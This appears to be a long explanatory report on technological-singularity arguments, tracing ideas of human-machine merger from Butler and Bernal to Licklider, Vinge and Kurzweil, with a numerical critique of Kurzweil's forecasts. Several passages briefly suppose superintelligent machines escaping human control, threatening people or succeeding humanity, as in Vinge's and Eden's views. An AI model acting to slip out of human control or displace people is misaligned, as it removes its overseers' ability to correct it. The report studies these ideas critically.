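# Singularity arguments about the boundary between humans and their technology

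## What is the technological singularity, and which boundary is it said to remove?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to follow or predict, usually because something more intelligent than a human has begun to drive it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Some people who expect a singularity also expect it to remove the boundary between humans and the machines they build. Kurzweil includes this merger in his definition, although older definitions do not. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his description of the Singularity as the event through which humans will have vastly multiplied their intelligence by 2045, "by merging with the intelligence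 we have created".

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who had died the year before. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In the previous sentence, von Neumann worries that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, so the context is a discussion of civilisation and its changing interests, with no mention of thinking machines.

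*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's study of the argument, starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than its human makers could. That machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Throughout this argument, humans and the machines that surpass them are separate.

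In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) connected the word "singularity" with the idea of a machine more intelligent than humans. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. He quoted Good's argument, including a condition that others tend to omit, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He then objected that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

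Vinge saw four ways for superhuman intelligence to arrive. Computers might become "awake", or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Only the network and interface routes join people with machines. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) still left the route open and defined the change only by its result, which was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

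### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" covered much more than Vinge's event. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and found three main groupings among them: accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already identified the same three groups and distinguished a modest version of each claim from a strong one.

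Accelerating change is the claim that technology helps to produce more technology, so that the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when a given invention will arrive. An exponential curve has no singular point, but one of the growth models that Sandberg reviews can produce one. In this model, the stock of knowledge X grows at the rate dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, and at g = 0.05 a year knowledge doubles about every 14 years indefinitely. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. With φ = 2, the same g and a starting stock of 1, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five and the next two and a half, and X reaches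 infinity after twenty years. Few people expect anything real to become infinite. Sandberg thinks that such a model can still fit the present and the near future, and that the infinity may mark a change of regime, in which factors missing from the equation take over.

Vinge makes the claim about prediction. In its modest form, minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from anything in human history. In its strong form, nobody can foresee that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires a mind at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level.

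Chalmers treats Good's intelligence explosion as the central sense of "singularity". The strong version requires each improvement in intelligence to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is below one, the process dies out. Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which AIs design faster processors and then run on them. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Faster minds are not necessarily more intelligent, so either explosion could happen without the other. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by what AI would have to improve to keep progress accelerating: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these plus chip production.

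The three claims contradict one another in their strong forms. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Yudkowsky points out that this forecaster is predicting a period that is unpredictable under the strong claim about prediction, and assuming a pace that an intelligence explosion would break. The differences also matter when interpreting recent statements. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim about acceleration, and someone could accept it while doubting Good's argument.

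None of this implies that humans and machines will merge. Technology could accelerate for a long time and remain a set of tools. The strong claim about prediction counts against forecasts of a merger, since these are forecasts about life after the singularity. An intelligence explosion may or may not involve a merger. Yudkowsky illustrates it with people who use brain implants to design better brain implants, while Good's version needs only machines. Of Sandberg's nine meanings, the closest to a merger is the "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation. One model for it is how single cells became parts of many-celled bodies, and some theorists expect humanity to become part of a global superorganism in the same way. But Sandberg includes under the same heading the possibility that artificial intelligences simply succeed humanity.

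Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, came to a similar view after almost a decade of work on the subject. He found that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but split into two scenarios. In one, artificial minds surpass humans and may threaten them. In the other, humans become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. Eden blames much of the confusion in the debate on people who mix the two up. Chalmers lists four possible places for humans in a world of much smarter machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Only integration is a merger. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers "outsiders", unaccelerated biological humans who watch a singularity without taking part and soon cannot make sense of it.

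Anyone who argues that a singularity will lead to a merger must therefore also assume either that superintelligence will be reached by enhancing human beings, or that people will be able and willing to join superintelligent machines once those exist. Chalmers allows that the merger could come before or after superintelligence.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can solve problems across many domains and carry knowledge between them, at roughly human level or above. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, describes it as a single system that does most or all of the tasks of today's specialised AI in a coordinated way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) emphasises a system's capacity to reflect on itself and to learn and adapt creatively. Superintelligence is well beyond AGI and far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual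 work. For Chalmers, it must be at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Rapaport's threshold for the singularity is much lower, at the point where an AGI exceeds human level at all, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether the singularity has come.

Intelligence amplification, the alternative to building a separate AI, means raising human intelligence with tools, networks or implants. One possible way to do this is with a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both.

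A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings in enough detail to behave as that brain does. Uploading means moving or copying a person's mind into a computer, usually through such an emulation. Chalmers describes several procedures. In a destructive upload, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. In a gradual upload, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons one at a time and then replace them. A nondestructive upload would copy the brain and leave the original intact. An engineer could in principle check whether an emulation behaves like the original brain, but this would not settle whether the person has moved into the computer, as the word "uploaded" suggests.

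### Four boundaries

"Merger" can mean any process by which humans and their machines come to form one system. This definition doesn't specify which boundary used to separate them, and there are at least four candidates.

One such boundary is the body. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone outside the ear, turns it into electrical signals and sends these through electrodes in the inner ear to the auditory nerve. The device is part of how its wearer hears, but it does not move her reasoning, her memory or her self.

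The boundary between people and their technology can also be drawn according to where thinking takes place. Suppose a man with a failing memory writes every address and appointment in a notebook, carries it everywhere, and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. The notebook isn't connected to his nervous system, but if remembering is something he does jointly with the notebook, part of his thinking takes place outside his head.

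The boundary of identity separates a person from everything else. In the case of an uploaded mind, a woman dies in the scanner and a computer then runs a program with her memories and personality. If she survives as that program, a human being has continued as a machine; otherwise, the machine has replaced her. Kurzweil has argued that the self already lacks clear edges, writing in Edge's *One Half of an Argument* that the part of the universe he considers "myself" is "not at all clear cut". This may make survival in a computer easier to imagine, but it does not establish that the woman would survive.

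The last sense of the boundary concerns society. A town's residents might include people with implants, uploads, programs that never had a body, and mixtures of all these, so a census could not sort them into humans and AIs. Computerworld's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything* reports Kurzweil's prediction that human and computer intelligence will "fuse and become indistinguishable", which fits this sense. However, two things can be hard to distinguish without having fused. For example, a program that passes for a person in a text conversation has not fused with anybody.

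A change at one of these boundaries need not bring a change at another. The implant enters the body but doesn't extend thought, and the notebook extends thought from outside the body. Uploads might be the same people they were before and still live under laws that strictly separate them from biological humans. Surgeons have fitted cochlear implants for decades, which is good evidence that devices can join the nervous system but no evidence that anyone would survive being scanned and uploaded.

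The fourfold sorting helps in reading the singularity writers, who do not use it and often move from one sense to another. Vinge's discussion of intelligence amplification, for instance, includes a researcher with a good workstation (thinking), artificial limbs wired to nerves (body), and egos that merge and copy themselves (identity). Success with the workstation makes the merging and copying of egos seem more plausible than it should.

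This report examines Goertzel's 2007 claim that, if a singularity comes, humans and the technology they build will stop being two separate things. He made the claim in "Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity", an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that replied to Kurzweil's book and to the computer scientist Drew McDermott's criticism of it. According to the summary by Proulx (2007), Goertzel found Kurzweil too sure of his predictions but took the singularity seriously as a hypothesis.

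## Who argued before Kurzweil that humans and machines would join?

The argument is more than a century older than Kurzweil's book. The English writer Samuel Butler took opposite sides of it in two articles for a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, both included in his *Canterbury Pieces*. In 1863 he described machines as a new form of life that would succeed humanity, and in 1865 as limbs that people had added to their own bodies. Most later authors leaned towards one of these positions. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took a position between them in 1960, when he proposed that a computer could be a partner.

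### Butler's successors and Butler's limbs

"Darwin Among the Machines" appeared less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a kingdom of their own, shaped by their usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. Machines had developed from the lever to the engines of a great steamship far faster than any animal had ever changed. Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat humans kindly, since they would still need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. Then he called for every machine to be destroyed, and said that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

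In this version, humans and machines remain two races with interdependent interests rather than joining. The social boundary between them therefore stays where it was, and only their ranking changes.

Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), Butler corrected "a previous correspondent", who was himself. He now thought it a mistake to regard machines as separate beings. He argued that an animal's limbs change over millions of years without its control, but an ape that picks up a stick has gained a limb by forethought. Carrying sticks helped make the ape upright, and examining things with its hands made its mind grow. Bees, which never learned to add anything to their bodies, stayed much as they were. Butler called the human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal" whose tools are part of both body and mind, since an umbrella is an organ and memory "goes in a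 pocket-book".

The weak point in Butler's argument is that very little is needed for something to count as a limb. He described a railway train as a foot that five hundred people may own at once. If a ticket makes the train part of a passenger's body, then "part of the body" means little more than "at one's disposal". Butler took this to the comic conclusion that rich and poor are different species. He admitted that some of this was open to question, but went on to assert "with strictly scientific accuracy" that the Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. His argument still supports the much weaker claim that tools have shaped the people who grow up with them, but not the claim that people and their tools are one thing.

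In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the two positions to rival writers in a country that has abolished machinery. Oddly, the writer who fears machines is the one who disputes the boundary between humans and machines. "Who can draw the line?" he asks about consciousness. He argues that an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup, because both hold an egg, even though the hen makes the shell inside her body. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. His opponent, in the chapter called *The Machines*, replies that a spade is a lengthened forearm and that machines are only limbs, which people leave lying about the world.

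Both writers blur the line between bodies and devices, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether machines will ever have purposes of their own. A limb has no purposes of its own, so comparing machines to limbs doesn't rebut the view that machines may acquire them. In the novel the fearful writer wins, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. The defender of machines also worries that, with so much help, the human body might waste away until a person was "nothing but soul and mechanism".

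### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

Half a century later, J. D. Bernal, a young Cambridge scientist, proposed something close to that as a goal. The two ideas may be connected. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* traces a line from Butler to E. M. Forster, whose story "The Machine Stops" has machines sustaining human life, and on to Bernal, who developed the same image twenty years after Forster.

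In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) tried to make prediction methodical. He extended present knowledge in one field at a time, assuming that everything else stayed the same, and then combined the results. Like Butler, he began his account of the body with tools. He argued that the first ape to use a stone was already modifying its structure, and that clothes and spectacles continued the process. But these all stay outside the living tissue, and Bernal thought the decisive step would be putting devices inside it.

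Bernal took that step because he thought the brain was the part of the body that mattered. Machinery had made muscles largely useless, and a civilised worker's limbs were "mere parasites" that consumed nine-tenths of the energy in his food, while his work called for more senses and hands than he had. Bernal imagined a physiologist with a broken neck who must choose between his body and his life. A supply of fresh blood could keep the brain alive. Bernal said this experiment was three-quarters solved because someone had already done it on a dog. Nerve impulses are electrical, so surgeons could connect the nerves to instruments. The patient would become a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs, a box of lenses for his eyes, and appendages like those of a crustacean. Healthy people would make the change too, after 60 to 120 years of "larval" life spent on dancing,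 poetry and love-making.

Bernal anticipated the objection that responsive instruments outside an unaltered body might give the same control without surgery. He replied that the first patients would at least be better off than dead, and that human physiology must eventually become the limit on progress. The first reply applies only to people who are dying, and the second is a forecast with little evidence behind it. The computers people later used, with screens and keyboards, are the kind of external instruments the objection describes.

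Bernal then moved from the body to identity. He argued that a surgeon who can connect a nerve to a machine can also connect it to another person's brain, and that several permanently connected brains would become one compound mind. This mind might never die, because new members would replace those who died while the shared memories remained. Synthetic parts would eventually replace the brain cells themselves. Bernal asserted that consciousness would continue through this replacement, but he gave no argument for it, and he conceded elsewhere in the book that such close contact between brains would impair "the very existence of the ego".

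Bernal also doubted that everyone would change. He guessed that scientists and people who thought like them, about a tenth of the population, might transform themselves and leave for space. The rest would live contentedly in a "human zoo", unaware that anyone was observing them. He thought the scientists' need for recruits and workers from outside, and their loyalty to their own kind, would work against such a split, but he expected both to weaken. So in Bernal's scheme, removing the boundary of the body creates a new one in society, between altered and unaltered humans. A New Zealand newspaper notice headed *The Man of the Future* called the essay "briskly dogmatic and provocative".

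### Turchin and Feinberg

Goertzel names two further forerunners, the Soviet computer scientist Valentin Turchin and the American physicist Gerald Feinberg. Neither straightforwardly argued that people would join with machines.

Turchin's theory is about levels of organisation. Molecules came to copy themselves, cells formed bodies, and intelligent animals formed societies. Turchin called these steps metasystem transitions, and the Principia Cybernetica Project's page on his book *The Phenomenon of Science* explains them as the emergence of a higher level of control. In this theory, language is an extension of the brain, shared by all members of a society. The book describes science as a further step, the growing "super-brain" of humanity as a whole. Turchin developed the book in the 1960s. It was never published in the Soviet Union, and the English edition came out in 1977.

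The next transition would be physical. In *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn (1990) foresaw "human super-beings" made of people whose nervous systems connect directly. They expected only some people to choose this, and thought those people would be the ones to explore the cosmos. These super-beings closely resemble Bernal's compound minds, since in both cases people merge with other people and machines provide the connections. To get from Turchin's view to Goertzel's claim, one has to add that the connections become part of the new being. The analogy with cells shows that independent units have combined before, which makes another such step conceivable, but it gives no reason to think that humans will be the next units to combine.

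Gerald Feinberg, the Columbia physicist who proposed the tachyon, a faster-than-light particle, published *The Prometheus Project* in 1968. *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021), a short appreciation by a physicist, ranks it among the first serious books outside science fiction on AI and genetic engineering, and credits Feinberg with seeing that both would change the human species. Feinberg argued that a conscious mind despairs when it recognises that it is finite, so people can never be lastingly content as they are. He therefore wanted "a transformation of man into something very different from what he is now", a line Branscomb quoted in *The need for long-range goals*, a 1969 review of the book. New genes would serve this purpose as well as machines, so Feinberg is a forerunner of human enhancement more than of merger with machines.

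Feinberg wanted hundreds of millions of people to debate humanity's long-range goals, and his more original point was that they should do it soon, because within a few decades technology might have changed them so much that they could no longer judge the change with detachment. Bernal had noticed the same difficulty, that people who get what they want become different and then want something else, but he welcomed it as a guard against staleness. Branscomb, a physicist who had just become head of the US National Bureau of Standards, rejected Feinberg's premises. He doubted that people could yet supply an objective ethics for such decisions, or that science understood the world well enough for them to choose safely. If he was right, holding the debate early would not help much. He advised keeping humanity's options open and preserving variety in the gene pool.

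### Licklider's partnership

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its model from the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food, yet they remain two organisms. Licklider contrasted this with "mechanically extended man", in which the human supplies the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion of success, and the equipment only extends the arm or the eye. Butler's spade fits that description. Licklider also described the reverse case, automated systems in which the remaining human operators do whatever engineers have failed to automate. Symbiosis differs from both, and it concerns the boundary between human and machine in thinking, so it requires no surgery.

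For evidence, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as working time in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures to a common form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. Worse, he noticed that he often chose problems because the clerical work was feasible.

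This was one man observing himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate and that the main thing he seemed to do was keep records. If the figure is right, a computer that did all the preparatory work instantly would leave him with the other 15 per cent, and he could get through between six and seven times as many problems (1/0.15) in the same hours. The human's thinking time limits the speed of any partnership that divides the work this way, so going faster would require the machine to do some of the thinking too.

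In Licklider's rough division of the work, people would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely events, while computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and test models. He thought language might be the most serious obstacle to this partnership, because a programmer had to specify every step for a computer, whereas people give each other goals and leave the steps open. Someone leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example, doesn't plan the whole route in detail.

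Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. To avoid a quarrel with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. He claimed only that there would be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together. The fig and the wasp stay together because each needs the other, but Licklider's computers would need people only until they could set goals and judge results themselves. He wrote that people would do this work "at least in the early years".

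### Moravec's heirs and Vinge's second road

The roboticist Hans Moravec embraced the outcome that Butler had presented as a threat. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its knowledge and culture but not its genes. People would live for a time off the machines' work and then fade away, like aged parents whose children have gone out into the world. Whether this crosses the boundary of human society depends largely on what "descendants" means. If whoever carries on human culture counts as human, the machines are the next generation and there is no boundary to cross. No living person joins with a machine in this process, but Moravec separately proposed that a surgeon could replace a person's brain with a machine bit by bit.

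In 1993, Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence might be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than the AI projects most discussions assumed. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human case, he reasoned, so building on a working mind should be simpler than understanding minds and constructing one from nothing. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

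Vinge first suggested ways for humans and computers to think together. He wanted chess tournaments for human-computer teams, decision aids that users could guide as well as consult, and office networks whose designers would regard the whole working group as a "combination organism". He then discussed connecting computers to the body. He wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that one into the optic nerve might carry about a million. But to build the faster link, engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. This weakens his claim that amplifying human intelligence is easier than creating artificial intelligence, because fast implants, unlike workstations, require an understanding of the brain.

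Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but he could not show that it was. Amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have taught humans to compete to the death. A mind that engineers designed from scratch might be kinder. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors. Even then, he thought, a mind that lives for thousands of years without growing begins to repeat itself like a tape loop, and one that keeps growing may eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it once was.

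### How the dated predictions turned out

Butler gave no date of his own. The "ten thousand years, or ten times that" in *Erewhon* comes from people who see no reason to worry. Bernal named no year either, but gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". In a foreword written in November 1968, he noted that energy supplies had far exceeded his predictions and that rockets had made space travel real, but he did not mention the brain in its cylinder. Feinberg hoped an international convention would meet within about two years to start his project, but there is no sign that it ever did.

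Licklider offered the most dates. He imagined "thinking centers" in ten or fifteen years that would combine a library with shared computers, and a network joining them. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, linked its first computers in 1969. Licklider had helped bring this about by running, from 1962, the Pentagon office that funded much of the early research on shared computing. He was less accurate about what programs would be able to do. He reported that several organisations would happily undertake to build a recogniser for 2,000 spoken words within five years, but in 1976 Harpy, a leading system at Carnegie Mellon University, still recognised only about a thousand. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do much thinking of military value by 1980, which proved too early. From this estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen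 to use it, but he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, a range too wide to be proved wrong.

Moravec's estimate is harder to judge because it depends on how much computing a brain does. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as a human brain was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, and that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the smaller gap would take about 15 years to close and the larger about 50.

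Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window that ends in four years. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. His prediction covers any route to superhuman intelligence, so an AI with no human component could fulfil it without humans and machines merging.

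## Why does Kurzweil expect humans to merge with their machines?

Kurzweil's prediction, unlike Vinge's, can come true only if people join with their machines. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), describes the Singularity as the event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and so "merge with AI". He expects it around 2045, the date he also gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). This merger would cross the boundaries of the body and of thinking. Kurzweil's reasoning in the two books comes down to five steps:

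1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, and will go on growing after engineers can shrink transistors no further.
2. A brain does a finite amount of computing, which Kurzweil puts at 10^16 calculations per second in the 2005 book and 10^14 in the 2024 book, so cheap hardware will eventually match it.
3. The software will follow the hardware within about a decade, and AI will reach human level by 2029.
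4. In the 2030s, tiny devices will link computers in the cloud to the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does most of our higher thinking.
5. The artificial part of each person's mind will keep growing exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence millions of times.

Steps 1 to 3 of Kurzweil's argument lead only to intelligent machines. Step 4 is the first that involves a change in people, and he has much less data for it.

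### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the growth in step 1 the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. *SingularityisNear Appendix*, on the 2005 book's website, sets out a simple model. Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. This is the φ = 1 case of the growth model that Sandberg reviews. Kurzweil adds that a successful industry attracts bigger budgets, which should shorten the doubling time.

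Kurzweil traces the trend in computing power from the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and engineers moved on to another. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, the latest of the five.

By 2024, according to Kurzweil, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months. In *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer reviewing Kurzweil's book fitted a line to eighty years of Kurzweil's data and got a doubling time of 18.4 months. He also noticed that the trend was flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up. Growth has been slower than Kurzweil expected. He told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that the power of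 information technology was doubling every year, which over 18 years would have meant a gain of about 262,000 times.

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. In his view, growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of a logistic curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling, as with world population and American oil production. On such a curve, a quantity at the "knee", where growth seems to take off, can grow only about another hundredfold. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies flatten, but says that people then replace them. This has happened four times in computing, though that does not guarantee it will happen again. Notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* describe a talk where Kurzweil granted that exponential trends have limits but called those limits "not very limiting". American oil production turned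 out to fit Kurzweil's argument better than Modis's, since output rose to new records once drillers learned to fracture shale.

Modis's figure allows a rough test. Kurzweil puts the knee of the curve, where it starts to steepen sharply, in the early 2020s. (Strictly, an exponential has no knee, because it grows by the same factor in every equal period.) If Modis is right and the knee did come then, computing per dollar should level off in the early 2030s, after about nine more years of growth at the present pace.

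Kurzweil also applies his law far beyond computers. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each built on the one before: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of people with technology, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. This makes the merger look like the next step in a series. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law by imagining slightly different histories, in which a meteor set life back by millions of years or the ancient Greeks had a small industrial revolution. If accidents like these could have moved the dates so far, no law determined them. They concluded that the general law was best seen as "a literary device". The law held up much better when restricted to computing, since they found it hard to imagine the last fifty years of technological civilisation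 without exponential progress in computers. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* adds that he picked technologies that fit his law and left out plenty that do not. These criticisms leave only a trend in computing, which gives no reason to think that a merger comes next.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil estimates the computation needed to match the human brain by scaling up from small regions of the nervous system whose work engineers have imitated. Moravec calculated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions to match each detection. That comes to 10^9 instructions per second for 0.02 grams of neurons. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier, which gives roughly 10^14. Lloyd Watts, who modelled the auditory system, needed 10^11 calculations per second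 to locate sounds as well as a person does. At least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons do this job, so the total is again about 10^14. A simulation of part of the cerebellum led to an estimate of 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

All three estimates assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per gram or per neuron, as the part researchers studied. They also cover only the computing needed to match the brain's general abilities. Kurzweil thought that uploading a particular person might require a computer to model individual connections, at around 10^19 calculations per second.

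In 2005 Kurzweil adopted 10^16 as a cautious figure for matching the brain's abilities. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, his 2024 book uses 10^14. The change removes a safety margin but leaves his underlying estimate the same. In an interview with himself in *About The Author*, on the website for his 2012 book How to Create a Mind, he explains that he had already arrived at about 10^14 in 2005 but allowed up to 10^16 to be conservative, and that newer neuroscience had given him 10^14 again.

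If the brain needs 100 times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, and computing per dollar doubles every 1.5 years, the hardware would arrive about 10 years later than he predicted. A hundredfold increase takes log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings, and 6.6 × 1.5 is about 10. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the error, an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay the hardware by about 15 years, and by a factor of a million, about 30.

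Kurzweil makes the same point in the 2005 book but gives shorter delays of about eight years for a factor of a thousand, fifteen for a million and twenty-one for a billion. Those figures require computing to double every eight to ten months. With the 16-month doubling time he reports in 2024, the delays are 13, 27 and 40 years.

Kurzweil cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second. That should have brought his predicted dates forward by about nine years, but he did not change them. Hardware had improved more slowly than he predicted. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020, but the graph in his 2024 book stays below 10^12 per dollar in 2023, so $1,000 then bought less than 10^15. The lower brain estimate makes up for much or all of that shortfall, whether or not he intended it to.

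### Where the year 2045 comes from

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil dated the Singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, each year's new machines would then add 10^26 calculations per second, about the capacity of all living human brains (10^10 people at 10^16 each). He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 by the mid-2040s, when a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He thought the change would then be profound enough to call the Singularity.

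As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil does not explain why the threshold is a billion. Machines that double humanity's total capacity every year might seem disruptive enough, and they would arrive in the early 2030s. His timeline also requires a doubling every five or six months, because going from 10^17 to 10^26 between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes 30 doublings. At one every 16 months, they would take 40 years, moving the date into the 2070s, or the 2060s with the lower brain estimate. Higher spending or more efficient programs could close some of this gap. In 2024 Kurzweil uses a different measure, a person's intelligence multiplied "many millions-fold", but nobody has said how to count that.

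### Lanier, Allen and the software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, complained that software does not keep up with hardware. He said large programs become bloated and brittle, and faster chips do not fix them. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil replied that speech-recognition software had improved. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By the early 2000s, when he was writing, $50 bought one that recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He conceded that programmers' productivity was doubling only about every six years, compared with every year for processors.

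Kurzweil makes a large concession by accepting that productivity in writing software doubles only every six years, while hardware performance doubles every year. Over thirty years, doubling every year gives a billionfold gain, and doubling every six years gives a 32-fold gain. If human-level AI takes 100 times more programming than he assumed, the delay is 6.6 doublings of six years each, or about 40 years. The same error in his hardware estimate would cause a delay of about seven years.

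He proposed to get round this by copying the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were doubling in size, and he expected working models to follow soon. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised this step in 2011. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument, the software for human-level AI would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 unless science sped up massively, and they expected it to slow down because of what they called the "complexity brake". Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes their explanation that researchers who go deeper into natural systems need "more and more specialized knowledge" to describe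 them. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand as scientists learn more.

This objection applies to Kurzweil's model, in which dW/dt = bV and b is a constant, so the millionth piece of knowledge takes no more computing than the first. If the computing required instead rises in proportion to what people already know, b falls as 1/W and knowledge grows linearly, however fast the computers get. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain may be growing exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

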